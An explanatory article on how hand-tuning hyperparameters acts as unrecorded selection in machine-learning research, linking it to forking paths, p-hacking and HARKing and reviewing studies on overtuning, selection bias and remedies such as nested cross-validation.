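# Hand-tuning of hyperparameters as hidden selection in machine-learning research

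## Hyperparameters, held-out data and the forking-paths problem

In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a setting that a researcher chooses before training a model, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the speed at which it learns. Training then finds the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Nobody has a general recipe for choosing hyperparameters. Practitioners often set them by trial and error or leave them at default values, according to the textbook chapter *Hyperparameter Optimization* in Dive into Deep Learning.

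In hand-tuning, a researcher trains a model with one configuration, which is a set of values for all the hyperparameters, and scores it on data not used in training. Each such run is a trial. The researcher uses the score to decide what to change, then trains again, and repeats this until the result is good enough to publish. The paper often reports only the winning configuration, so readers cannot tell how many trials it took to find.

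Hand-tuning is therefore a search over models that leaves no record. It can make a model look better than it is, and can favor a new method over an old one that was tuned less. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does in practice. Psychologists and statisticians debated a closely related problem in the early 2010s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### One model and its settings

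CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each of which shows one of ten kinds of thing (a frog, a truck, an airplane). A ResNet is a neural network with shortcuts that carry the signal past some of its layers. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers to name what is in these photographs. The number of layers is itself a hyperparameter. For each network they also tuned five others:

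- The learning rate is the size of the step by which training adjusts the weights. Steps that are too large overshoot, and steps that are too small get nowhere in the time available.
- Weight decay pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, which discourages the network from memorising its training images.
- Momentum is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next one.
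- The number of training steps sets how long training lasts.
- The random seed fixes the random numbers from which the weights start.

Unlike other hyperparameters, the seed has no value that a researcher would have reason to prefer, but it still matters. Fregonara and colleagues analysed which settings counted most and found that the learning rate came first on every benchmark they used, with 24–32% of the total importance, while the seed accounted for 16–28%.

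### Three sets of data

A large network can memorise the answers. Fregonara and colleagues checked this by training networks on the same images they later used to score them, and every network reached 100% accuracy on both of their image benchmarks. Such a score doesn't show how well a network will do on new photographs, so researchers split their data. They use the training set to learn the weights, the validation set to compare configurations, and the test set to estimate, once and at the end, how well the chosen model does on new cases.

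It may not be obvious why two held-out sets are necessary. The reason is that choosing uses up data too. Write λ for a configuration and D for a particular sample of images. The accuracy that a researcher measures is then

measured accuracy = A(λ) + B(λ, D)

where A(λ) is the model's accuracy over all images of that kind, and B(λ, D) is an accident of which images ended up in the sample. A researcher who keeps the configuration with the highest validation score favours high A, which is the point of the exercise, but also favours high B, which is luck. On the test set B is a fresh accident, and nobody has selected for it. Fleuret, in *Proper evaluation protocols*, a set of course notes, accordingly teaches a separate validation set as the standard strategy for tuning.

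### One analysis, many possible analyses

Psychologists usually report p-values instead of accuracies. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, this rule should produce a false positive one time in twenty.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that this guarantee can fail even for an honest researcher who runs exactly one test. The 5% refers to many hypothetical repetitions of the study with new data. If the researcher would have run a different test on different data, those repetitions include the other tests, each with its own chance of coming out significant. In Gelman and Loken's notation, a researcher who fixes the analytic choices φ in advance computes T(y; φ) from the data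 y, while one who lets the data guide the choices computes T(y; φ(y)). Both run a single test, but only the first can interpret the p-value in the usual way.

Suppose there is no real effect, and a researcher could test either of two independent groups of the same size, men or women. She plots the data, sees a larger apparent effect among the women, and tests only them at the 5% level. Although she computes only one p-value, she gets a significant result whenever either group would have given one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

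Gelman and Loken took their own examples from published psychology. In 2013 Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink shirts than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. Their data came from 100 internet volunteers and 24 college students. The theory was that red and pink signal sexual interest, so a difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would have fitted it just as well. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. Another team, in the same journal and year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have used the second rule and truthfully said they were following the literature.

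Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work and had not searched the data for a significant result. Gelman and Loken believed them but thought the reply missed the point, which was whether the analysis would have been the same had the data come out differently. Beall and Tracy had not pre-registered the analysis, that is, written down the question, method and evaluation before seeing the results.

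This criticism is odd because it concerns analyses that nobody ran, and Gelman and Loken concede that it might seem unfair. They answer that anyone who relies on a p-value already accepts reasoning about data that never occurred. I find no good reply to this in the shirt researchers' defence, but the argument has limits that its admirers sometimes forget.

The forking-paths argument does not show that the shirt finding is false. Gelman and Loken guess that a replication under a preset protocol would have around a 5% chance of reaching significance. They also say that the problem would be minor with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error.

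*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) identified nine decisions in a published study's analysis and reanalysed its dataset with every combination of the plausible options, 3,072 in all. Only six combinations reproduced the original findings. The findings therefore depend heavily on the choice of analysis, though the count is not a false-positive rate because it does not show which combinations are right.

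### P-hacking and HARKing

Forking paths resemble a better-known fault, which is exploiting the many decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named these decisions "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed. A researcher who measured two related outcomes, tested each of them and their average, and counted any significant result as a success got a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Adding three more practices (collecting extra data after a disappointing test, controlling for gender when that helped, and dropping one of three experimental conditions) raised the rate to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students, in which listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" apparently made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

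The same three researchers later gave the name p-hacking to running many analyses on one dataset and reporting only the significant ones. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) counted themselves among the many who had dropped measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. Gelman and Loken, by contrast, describe a researcher who has seen only one result and has nothing to hide. They came to regret words like "fishing" because people who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

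HARKing is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. A researcher who found the shirt effect only in pink, and then wrote an introduction predicting pink, would be HARKing even if they had run only one test.

### A student tunes a network

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis*, apply these ideas to machine learning. They compare searching through hyperparameters for a desired result to p-hacking, and they count testing several ideas on a benchmark and publishing the most promising one as a form of HARKing.

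A student has designed a new kind of layer and wants to show that it improves a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. She sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and leaves the 10,000 test images alone. Her first trial scores 91.9% on the validation set. The validation curve, which plots that score during training, jumps up and down, so she lowers the learning rate and gets 92.5%. Now the network does much better on the training images than on the validation images, which suggests it is memorising. She adds data augmentation, randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, and gets 92.9%. Three more adjustments bring her to 93.4% on the sixth trial. The plain ResNet scores 93.1%, so she stops tuning and writes the paper.

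She had a sensible reason for each step, and each reason came from the validation images. If the curve had risen slowly and smoothly, she would have raised the learning rate. If the third trial had scored 93.4%, she would have stopped there. Her choices were therefore a function of the data, φ(y). There was also an element of fishing, since she saw six scores and kept the best. Her stopping rule also has a counterpart in psychology. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher started with ten observations per group, tested again after each additional observation per group, and stopped on reaching significance or fifty observations per group. The false-positive rate was 22%.

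If she decides that her layer works because it "stabilises training", and presents this as the idea she began with, she is HARKing too. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes how students try modifications until a publishable result appears, and then somebody supplies the explanation. It calls this "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the procedure that trains the weights.

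Still, most of what this student did is legitimate. The validation set exists for making choices, and she can read curves, follow hunches and stop when the model is good enough. Unlike the shirt researchers, she also has 10,000 test images that she has never looked at. Gelman and Loken recommend much the same arrangement to psychologists who can easily gather more data, who should explore first and then confirm on a new sample with a fixed protocol. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the experiment with enough people to give an estimated 99% chance of detecting it and got p = 0.59. If the student runs her chosen configuration on the test images once and reports that number, her six trials do not bias it.

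### Four ways it goes wrong

The student's first possible mistake is to report the tuned score. With 5,000 validation images and an accuracy near 93%, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about 0.35 percentage points. Her 93.4% is the highest of six such scores, so luck probably inflated it, and the expected inflation grows with the number of trials.

She may also have tuned her baseline, the existing method she is comparing against, less than her own layer. Suppose the plain ResNet's 93.1% came from a single run with settings copied from an old paper. Her layer had six attempts, so some or all of its 0.3-point lead may come from the extra tuning. A clean test set does not solve this problem, because both scores can be accurate and the comparison still unfair. Researchers often fine-tune the algorithms they favour to get the best possible result, according to the review *Sources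 of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022).

Looking at the test set is the mistake that textbooks warn about most. Suppose a student's image model scores 92.8% on the test set, and she adjusts the weight decay and tests again. Her model now depends on the test images, and the test set has become a second validation set. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that this dependence arises whenever a researcher changes a model after seeing a held-out score. Using the same data to choose hyperparameters and to report the score is called test-tuning, and it also happens in well-known work. GLUE is a set of language tasks whose organisers withhold the test answers. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version that scored best on GLUE's validation data and reported its score on those same data.

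Finally, she may choose the wrong model. The fourth configuration may have been better than the sixth but had worse luck with the validation images. Selection works only when the true difference between two configurations is larger than the difference due to chance, and in practice the true difference can be tiny. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, the 56-layer ResNet averaged 93.74% on CIFAR-10 and the 44-layer one 93.61%, with standard deviations between runs of 0.24 and 0.29 points. If that variation is roughly normal, comparing one run of each would put the 44-layer network ahead more than a third of the time.

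An inflated score does not by itself lead to a wrong choice. Fregonara and colleagues compared eight networks on each of five benchmarks. When they tuned one network on the test set and its rivals on validation data, that network moved up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases. When they tuned all eight on the test set, every score rose, but only two networks changed places with a neighbour on each of two benchmarks, and the top-ranked network stayed the same on all five.

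## Why the best of many trials looks better than it is

The student who tuned her new layer kept the highest of six validation scores, and that score was partly due to luck. A short calculation shows how fast the effect of luck grows with the number of trials.

### The best of n noisy scores

As before, each score is A(λ) + B(λ, D), the configuration's true accuracy plus an accident of which images ended up in the validation set. For one configuration that the researcher fixed in advance, B averages zero over many possible validation sets. Its standard deviation σ depends on the true accuracy a and the number of images m:

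σ = √(a(1 − a) / m)

With 1,000 validation images and a true accuracy of 80%, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points.

Suppose a researcher tries n configurations that all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Tuning cannot achieve anything here, yet the best score will nearly always come out above 80%. Let M be the largest of the n accidents B₁, …, Bₙ, and let E stand for an average over possible validation sets. Then E[M] is at most σ√(2 ln n), for the following reasons:

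1. For any positive number t, exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)], because the exponential curve bends upwards.
2. M is one of the accidents, so exp(tM) is no larger than the sum of all n terms exp(tB₁) + … + exp(tBₙ).
3. If the accidents are roughly normal, each of those terms averages exp(t²σ²/2), and the sum averages n·exp(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

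The formula gives an upper bound, which is somewhat too high for the numbers of trials that people actually run. If the chance errors are independent and normally distributed, the exact average of the largest one is lower, as the table shows for σ = 1.26 points.

| Trials | Ceiling σ√(2 ln n) | Exact average inflation | Exact average if errors correlate at 0.75 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 6 | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
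| 20 | 3.1 points | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |

Six trials already produce half the inflation of a hundred. A researcher who made "only a few" adjustments therefore has less of an excuse than it seems. The student had 5,000 validation images and an accuracy near 93%, so the same sum for her six trials gives about 0.45 points, and her lead over the plain ResNet was 0.3. (The link between the number of trials and the best score also underlies a way of reporting results, expected validation performance, which is the average best validation score that a given number of random trials would reach.)

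### Models judged on the same images

The last column of the table is more realistic because some photographs are hard for every network, so two configurations that share a validation set tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose two models each get 200 of the 1,000 images wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would get about 40 of the same images wrong. With a correlation of 0.75, that number rises to 160.

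To see what this does to the maximum, split each accident into a part Z that all the models share and a part W that belongs to one model alone:

B = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · W

Here ρ is the correlation, and Z and W both have standard deviation σ. If the validation set is easy, Z raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect which configuration wins. Z also averages zero, so only the W parts contribute to the expected inflation, which is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. At ρ = 0.75, that factor is √0.25, or one half.

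The ceiling σ√(2 ln n) still holds when the errors are correlated, because none of the four steps requires independence. But the steps do require that the researcher could have listed the n configurations before seeing any scores, which is not true of hand-tuning.

### An inflated score and a wrong choice

Configurations are rarely all equally good. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 configurations vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as that of the noise in their validation scores, and that errors are independent. The highest validation score then averages about 83.3%. Half of the 3.3-point excess is luck, so the true accuracy of the top-scoring configuration is about 81.7%. The highest true accuracy among the 20 would average 82.4%.

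The winning score is 1.7 points too high. An untouched test set corrects this, because the winner will score about 81.7% on it. The researcher has also passed over a configuration that was, on average, 0.7 points better. The test set can't fix this, because it measures only the winning configuration.

The more similar the candidates are, the more the best score depends on luck. Early in a search, a bad learning rate may lower the score by ten points, a difference so large that noise doesn't affect the choice. Later, the researcher is choosing among candidates that are nearly equal, and most of the difference between their scores is due to chance.

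In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured this optimism on simulated data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes of 20. Every sample had 6,000 gene measurements, none of which differed systematically between the classes, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. They then tuned a classifier that assigns each sample to the class with the nearer average profile. They tuned it by 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and scores each part using a classifier trained on the other nine. The tuned classifier's cross-validation error averaged 37.8%, although its true error was 50%.

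That bias is huge, but 40 samples is a tiny dataset, with a σ of about 8 points. Larger validation sets shrink the bias. *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, reports 480 searches of 30 trials each that fine-tuned small language models on one of two binary classification tasks. The winner's validation accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by an average of 0.2 points with 8,980 validation examples and just under 0.9 points with 1,257. Thirty equally good configurations with independent errors would have given gaps of roughly 0.6 and 2.6 points, assuming typical accuracies of 92% and 70%. The observed gaps were about a third as large, which is plausible if the models share mistakes and some configurations are plainly bad.

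*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) gives a real-data example of tuning that favored the worse model. It compares two versions of one classifier, a simple version with a single width setting for all input features and a flexible version with a separate setting for each feature. Because the simple version is a special case of the flexible one, the best flexible configuration is at least as good as the best simple one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible version did better on the criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but it made 22.8% errors on test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Across 13 datasets, the flexible version was significantly better on only one. With more settings to adjust, the search had more ways of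 fitting the quirks of a small sample.

### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave this harm a definition and measured how often it occurs. They call the configuration with the best validation score so far the incumbent. Each time a trial beats the record, the incumbent changes, so its validation error can only fall as the search goes on. Its error on new data can rise. They define

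overtuning = (test error of the current incumbent) − (lowest test error of any incumbent so far)

relative overtuning = overtuning ÷ (test error of the first configuration − lowest test error of any incumbent so far)

Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later incumbent reaches 16%, and the final one has 17% despite its better validation score. Overtuning is 1 point, and relative overtuning is 0.25 because a quarter of the 4-point improvement was lost. If the final test error were 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the researcher would have done better to stop after the first trial. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

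Validation error can be optimistic without any overtuning. In one of their examples, two successive incumbents have validation errors of 30% and 20% and test errors of 40% and 35%. Validation error is too low for both, and by more for the second, but the search still picked the better configuration. A search can also overtune and still be worthwhile. In another example, a search of ten trials ends with a test error of 22% after discarding an incumbent with a test error of 20%, while a researcher who tried one configuration and stopped has 35% and, by definition, no overtuning.

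Schneider and colleagues measured how common overtuning is by reanalysing seven public collections of tuning logs that contain both validation and test results for each configuration (FCNet, LCBench, PD1, TabRepo, TabZilla, WDTB, and the logs of an experiment on reshuffled data splits by Nagler and colleagues). All the runs used random search or a fixed grid of configurations. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. Relative overtuning stayed below 0.1 in about 70% of runs and was severe in about 10%.

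Overtuning varied greatly between collections. FCNet showed almost none, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling logs more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning. An average across collections therefore depends heavily on which ones are included.

The calculation omits about 38.5% of runs, those in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ratio's denominator is then close to zero and the ratio is meaningless. Many of these runs are probably harmless, because tuning made little difference. If all of them were, severe overtuning would affect about 6% of all runs. But the omitted runs also include every search whose first configuration had the best test score of any incumbent. If such a search moved on to a worse configuration, tuning only did harm. The share of all runs with severe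 overtuning could therefore be above or below 10%.

Schneider and colleagues also had to estimate test error from finite test sets. The lowest of several noisy test errors looks better than it is, so the gap between it and the final incumbent's error looks too large. Even two equally good incumbents would show some overtuning half the time. The 40% figure for runs with any overtuning is therefore probably too high. The severe cases should be less affected, since they depend only on whether the final configuration scored worse than the first.

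In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches from the reshuffling logs, each with 500 random trials, using 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Replacing a single 80/20 validation split with five repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation cut them by nearly 40%. The learning algorithm had a larger effect than either. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for Elastic Net, a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

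On a TU Dortmund page, Feurer says that overtuning was more common than the team expected, "although most of the time it does not hurt too much". The data support both claims for automated searches on mostly small problems. None of the seven collections includes hand-tuning.

### Random search and Bayesian search

Unlike random search, a human tuner uses earlier results to choose what to try next. The closest automated method to hand-tuning is Bayesian optimisation, which updates a statistical model after each trial to predict the scores of untried configurations. As Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, it then chooses the next trial by balancing exploration (trying uncertain settings) against exploitation (refining promising ones).

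In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) compared the two methods on 64 datasets, with 250 trials per search and 100 repetitions. They distinguish two sources of optimism. Selection is the best-of-n effect derived above, and it affects any search. Adaptation occurs when the search uses earlier validation scores to propose configurations that suit that particular validation set.

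One study separated the optimism that comes from picking the winner from any optimism already in the proposed configurations by looking at the average configuration proposed at each step. Under random search, the 200th configuration is no more likely to be lucky than the first, so its average optimism should be zero. Under Bayesian optimisation, average optimism rose gradually as the search went on. On a dataset of 48,842 records, with 500 of them used for validation, the last configurations proposed were on average about 0.8 points too optimistic, even before a winner was selected. The upward trend was statistically significant on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes, on 16 of 19 with more classes, and on only 3 of the 16 where the task was to predict a number.

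On the two-class datasets, the winners of Bayesian searches had validation accuracies an average of 3.3 points above their test accuracies (the median was 2.3). More validation data reduced this gap more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. On one large dataset, the Bayesian winner's gap was 1.1 times the random winner's with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. Both gaps shrank, but the part due to the search adapting to the validation set shrank more slowly than the rest.

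Bayesian optimisation still found better models. Schneider and colleagues report a similar pattern. In the reshuffling logs, Bayesian methods made some overtuning slightly more likely but reduced its size, and one of the two methods they tested chose configurations that did significantly better on new data. An adaptive search can therefore produce a more misleading score and still lead to a better choice. The question remains open, however, because Agbaria found more overtuning with the Bayesian method in much shorter searches on small language models.

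The figures may not apply to hand-tuning, because neither comparison included a person. A person runs fewer trials, which limits the overestimate, and also looks at far more than one score per trial.

### The random seed is one more setting

A researcher who trains the same configuration with ten random seeds and reports the best run is selecting among trials, even though only the seed changed. The best-of-n calculation applies again, with the spread between reruns in place of σ. The 56-layer ResNet that Fregonara and colleagues trained had a spread of 0.24 points, so the best of ten reruns would beat a typical run by about 0.37 points, and the best of 20 by about 0.45. Both gaps are larger than that network's average lead over the 44-layer one.

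A clean test set only partly corrects for choosing the best seed. A run can score well partly because of which images were in the validation set, and the test set removes that advantage. But a good seed can also produce a network that really is better than those from other seeds. Its test score is then correct for that network but too high for the method. Another researcher who follows the published recipe with a new seed should expect the average result. Whether seed selection is cheating therefore depends on whether the paper is presenting a trained network or, as most research papers do, making a claim about a training method.

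Researchers overlook other settings besides seeds, including how they clean, scale and filter their data. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats these preprocessing choices as hyperparameters. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) adds that a search can tune a program to the experiment's time limit or to a bug in the software.

### Statistical remedies and their costs

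*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* describes overtuning as a problem without an agreed solution. Some of the available remedies correct the score without improving the choice of configuration.

Nested cross-validation corrects the score when there is too little data to set aside a test set. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. Nested cross-validation separates the two with an inner and an outer loop. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. She runs the entire search on the other four, with its own inner cross-validation, and scores the winner on the part she set aside. She repeats this for each part and averages the five scores. Each search may choose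 different settings, so the average measures the tuning procedure rather than any one configuration.

On the data with no signal, Varma and Simon measured an average error of 54.2% with nested cross-validation, compared with 37.8% with ordinary cross-validation. They attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot be right for these data, because a classifier with nothing to learn is wrong half the time however many samples it has. A likelier cause is that they left out one sample at a time, which left 19 training samples from that sample's class and 20 from the other. This imbalance can tilt the classifier towards the wrong answer.

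Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier once on all the data, then cross-validated it with those settings fixed, a shortcut they had occasionally seen in published studies. The shortcut gave a lower error than nested cross-validation on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, and in many cases the difference was as large as the typical gap between competing methods. They also showed that a biased protocol can make one of several similar methods look better than the rest. Three similar classifiers performed about equally well when all were evaluated fairly, but when one of them instead used settings averaged from the first five data splits, it scored significantly better than the other two.

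Nested cross-validation takes much more computing time. With five outer parts, five inner parts and 20 configurations, it requires 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 training runs, against 20 with a single validation set. Franceschi and colleagues note that one 50-layer ResNet takes more than two hours to train on CIFAR-10 on a modest rented machine. At that rate, nested cross-validation would take about six weeks, and the search with a single validation set less than two days. Cawley and Talbot argued in 2010 that cheap parallel processors left little excuse for biased protocols. This is still true for small models on small datasets, where the bias is also largest. For large neural networks, a big untouched test set avoids the same bias with almost no extra computation.

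Repeated cross-validation inside the search reduces the noise in each trial's score, which improves the choice of configuration as well as the score estimate. It was the most dependable remedy in the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, but it multiplies the computation needed for every trial. Setting aside extra data just for picking the final winner can lead to worse models. Schneider and colleagues report that this happened when Lévesque tried it while tuning classifiers on 118 datasets, because the search had less data to work with.

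**Reshuffled splits** take less computation. The researcher draws a new random split for each trial instead of judging every configuration on one fixed validation set. This increases the best-of-n inflation, because sharing a validation set would make errors correlate and so limit the inflation. But similar settings share more of their luck, so a fixed validation set can make a whole neighbourhood of mediocre settings look good and draw the search towards it. With new splits, neighbours have separate luck, so a region is less likely to look good by chance.

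The evidence on reshuffling is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to configurations that did better on new data when trials used a single holdout split and ROC AUC, a ranking-based score. Nagler and colleagues had reported that reshuffling helps most in this setting. Across all the settings in the same logs, however, it raised the odds of overtuning slightly. Reshuffling is therefore a reasonable choice for researchers who can evaluate only one split per trial, provided that nobody reports the winning validation score as a test result.

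Stopping the search early is the only remedy that saves computing time. Makarova and colleagues proposed ending a Bayesian search once the improvement still likely is smaller than the noise in the cross-validation score. This makes sense because any later gains would be mostly luck. In simulated data, Cawley and Talbot saw true error fall for the first 30 to 40 steps of a search and then slowly rise, while the cross-validation error kept improving. But when Schneider and colleagues tested the rule, it reduced the size of overtuning only a little. They suggest that stopping too soon can miss configurations that really are better. The rule also needs an estimate of the noise in the cross-validation score, and no unbiased estimate exists.

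## Tuning by hand and the attempts that go unrecorded

The best-of-n formula needs a value for n, and papers about hand-tuned models rarely give one. Few people who tune by hand count their trials, and some of what they do is hard to count even in principle. In one experiment, researchers at Delft University of Technology had people tune on a web page that logged every trial.

### Thirty-one people tune the same network

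Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, asked 31 people to tune SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, to tell apart ten kinds of photograph. The dataset had 13,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test images. The researchers kept the names of the network and dataset secret so that nobody could look up good settings. Every participant had the same hardware, the same random seed, the same 15 hyperparameters and at most 120 minutes.

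Each participant entered a configuration, watched the training error as the network learned, and could cancel a run that looked hopeless. A completed run returned a validation accuracy. The participant then either tried another configuration or submitted a final choice. Anand and colleagues trained each final choice ten times, with ten different seeds, and scored it on the test images. The 31 participants tried 463 configurations, or about 15 each.

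The starting point mattered. Four hyperparameters began blank, including the number of passes through the training images and the number of images per step. The other eleven were preset to common defaults, such as a learning rate of 0.001. A large majority of the participants with some experience left all eleven unchanged in their first trial and adjusted from there, while the novices changed them right away. Everyone who started from the defaults finished with an accuracy above 50%, while 320 random configurations averaged 41.8%.

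After the first trial, the researcher uses each result to choose what to try next. Gencoglu and colleagues describe the usual routine of grad student descent. Several students start from a baseline or the best published model, measure its performance and change something. If the score improves a little, they make more changes in the same direction. They stop when nothing nearby does better. This is a greedy local search, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. Gencoglu and colleagues give no figures on how many researchers work this way, and their description leaves out what a good tuner learns from a failed run.

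Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 practitioners and heard a more favorable account of hand-tuning. Some tune by hand because it teaches them how a model behaves. They guess what a hyperparameter does, change it and see immediately whether they were right. The Delft data fit both accounts. Participants could tag each value with a reason, and novices mostly chose "It is just a guess", a tag that became rarer as experience increased (a rank correlation of −0.58). However, novices also attributed 22% of their values to past experience with deep learning, which they did not have, so the tags are not fully reliable.

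In the Delft study, participants stopped searching when they thought the accuracy had peaked or when their two hours ran out. A researcher writing a paper may stop when a deadline arrives, the computing budget runs out or a score beats the baseline. If the researcher stops because of the score, the number of trials depends partly on luck.

The paper is usually the only record of a hyperparameter search. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, reviewed 56 papers from leading software-engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 41 discussed tuning, but only 14 gave the ranges searched and only 4 gave the best values found. None gave the best values for the baselines.

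In the Delft experiment, participants with more deep-learning experience reached higher accuracy. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Experienced participants also needed fewer trials to reach a given accuracy. Even among the 11 experts, accuracy differed by as much as 5 percentage points, although they had all tuned the same network on the same data with the same seed and time limit.

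That last figure is the largest gap among 11 people, and "expert" meant more than nine months of experience. The test set of 500 images also adds noise, with a standard error of about 2 points, though some of it cancels because everyone's network was tested on the same images. The study covered one small network on one task for two hours. Still, Anand and colleagues have a strong case that the person doing the tuning is part of the experiment, and papers almost never describe that person.

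The participants' final choices averaged 55.9%, while single random configurations averaged 41.8%. This does not show that people beat random search, because each participant chose from about 15 trials. The random configurations had a standard deviation of 24.3 points, so the best of 15 would probably score far above their average.

### Hand-tuning beside automatic search

In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program tries every combination, so the number of trials is known in advance. Five values for each of four hyperparameters make 625 trials. In a random search, the researcher gives a range and a distribution for each hyperparameter, and the program draws configurations until it uses up a budget, such as 12 hours. Bayesian optimisation also needs ranges and a budget.

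| Method | Search space | Number of trials | End of the search | What another researcher needs to repeat it |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Grid search | A list of values for each hyperparameter | The list lengths multiplied together | The last combination | The lists |
| Random search | A distribution for each hyperparameter | As many as the budget allows | The end of the budget | The distributions, the random-number generator and its seed |
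| Bayesian optimisation | A range for each hyperparameter | As many as the budget allows | The end of the budget | The ranges, the seeds, the statistical model with its own settings, and the rule for picking the next trial |
| Hand-tuning | Whatever the researcher thinks of | Unknown without a log | The researcher's decision | Not repeatable: a log can show the values but not the reasons for them |

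The last column follows Hasebrook and colleagues, who consider hand-tuning impossible to replicate because it depends on experience and on reasons the tuner may not be aware of.

With a defined search space and a known number of trials, researchers can also calculate how thorough a search was. If a fraction p of the space contains good configurations, K random trials will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which three hyperparameters matter and half of each one's range is good. Then p is 1/8, and 23 trials give a 95% chance of success. Researchers cannot do this calculation for a hand search, because its trials are not drawn from a distribution.

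In practice, researchers mix manual tuning with grid search. Franceschi and colleagues describe users who run a grid, look at the results, then run a finer grid around the best point or shift the grid's edges and run it again. A paper that reports "a grid search over 20 configurations" may accurately describe the last of several grids but omit the earlier ones.

Automatic search also often finds better settings than hand-tuning. In 2012, Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to tune a small network on CIFAR-10 and cut its test error by 3% compared with a human expert's settings, which had been the state of the art. Chen and colleagues later used Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and raised its win rate in self-play games from 50% to 66.5%. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that hand-tuning outperforms advanced methods.

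Practitioners gave some good reasons for tuning by hand. One had altered a standard network, did not know what would go wrong, and wanted to see each failure as it happened. Another needed a model whose output varied smoothly, which is hard to measure with a score. Others wanted to avoid connecting a search library to their computing cluster. Research communities also influence the choice of method. One academic thought Bayesian optimisation suited the problem better but tuned by hand because colleagues in the field did not value extensive searches. Two others chose grid search to avoid having to explain Bayesian optimisation in their papers.

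### Why nobody can recover the count afterwards

A finished model's weights don't show whether its settings were a researcher's first guess or her fiftieth attempt. She could try to reconstruct the number of attempts from memory or old files, but she would first have to decide what counts as a trial. She learned nothing about the settings from a run that crashed because of a bug. But if she cancelled a run after two minutes because the error wasn't falling, she compared that configuration with the others, even though it never received a score.

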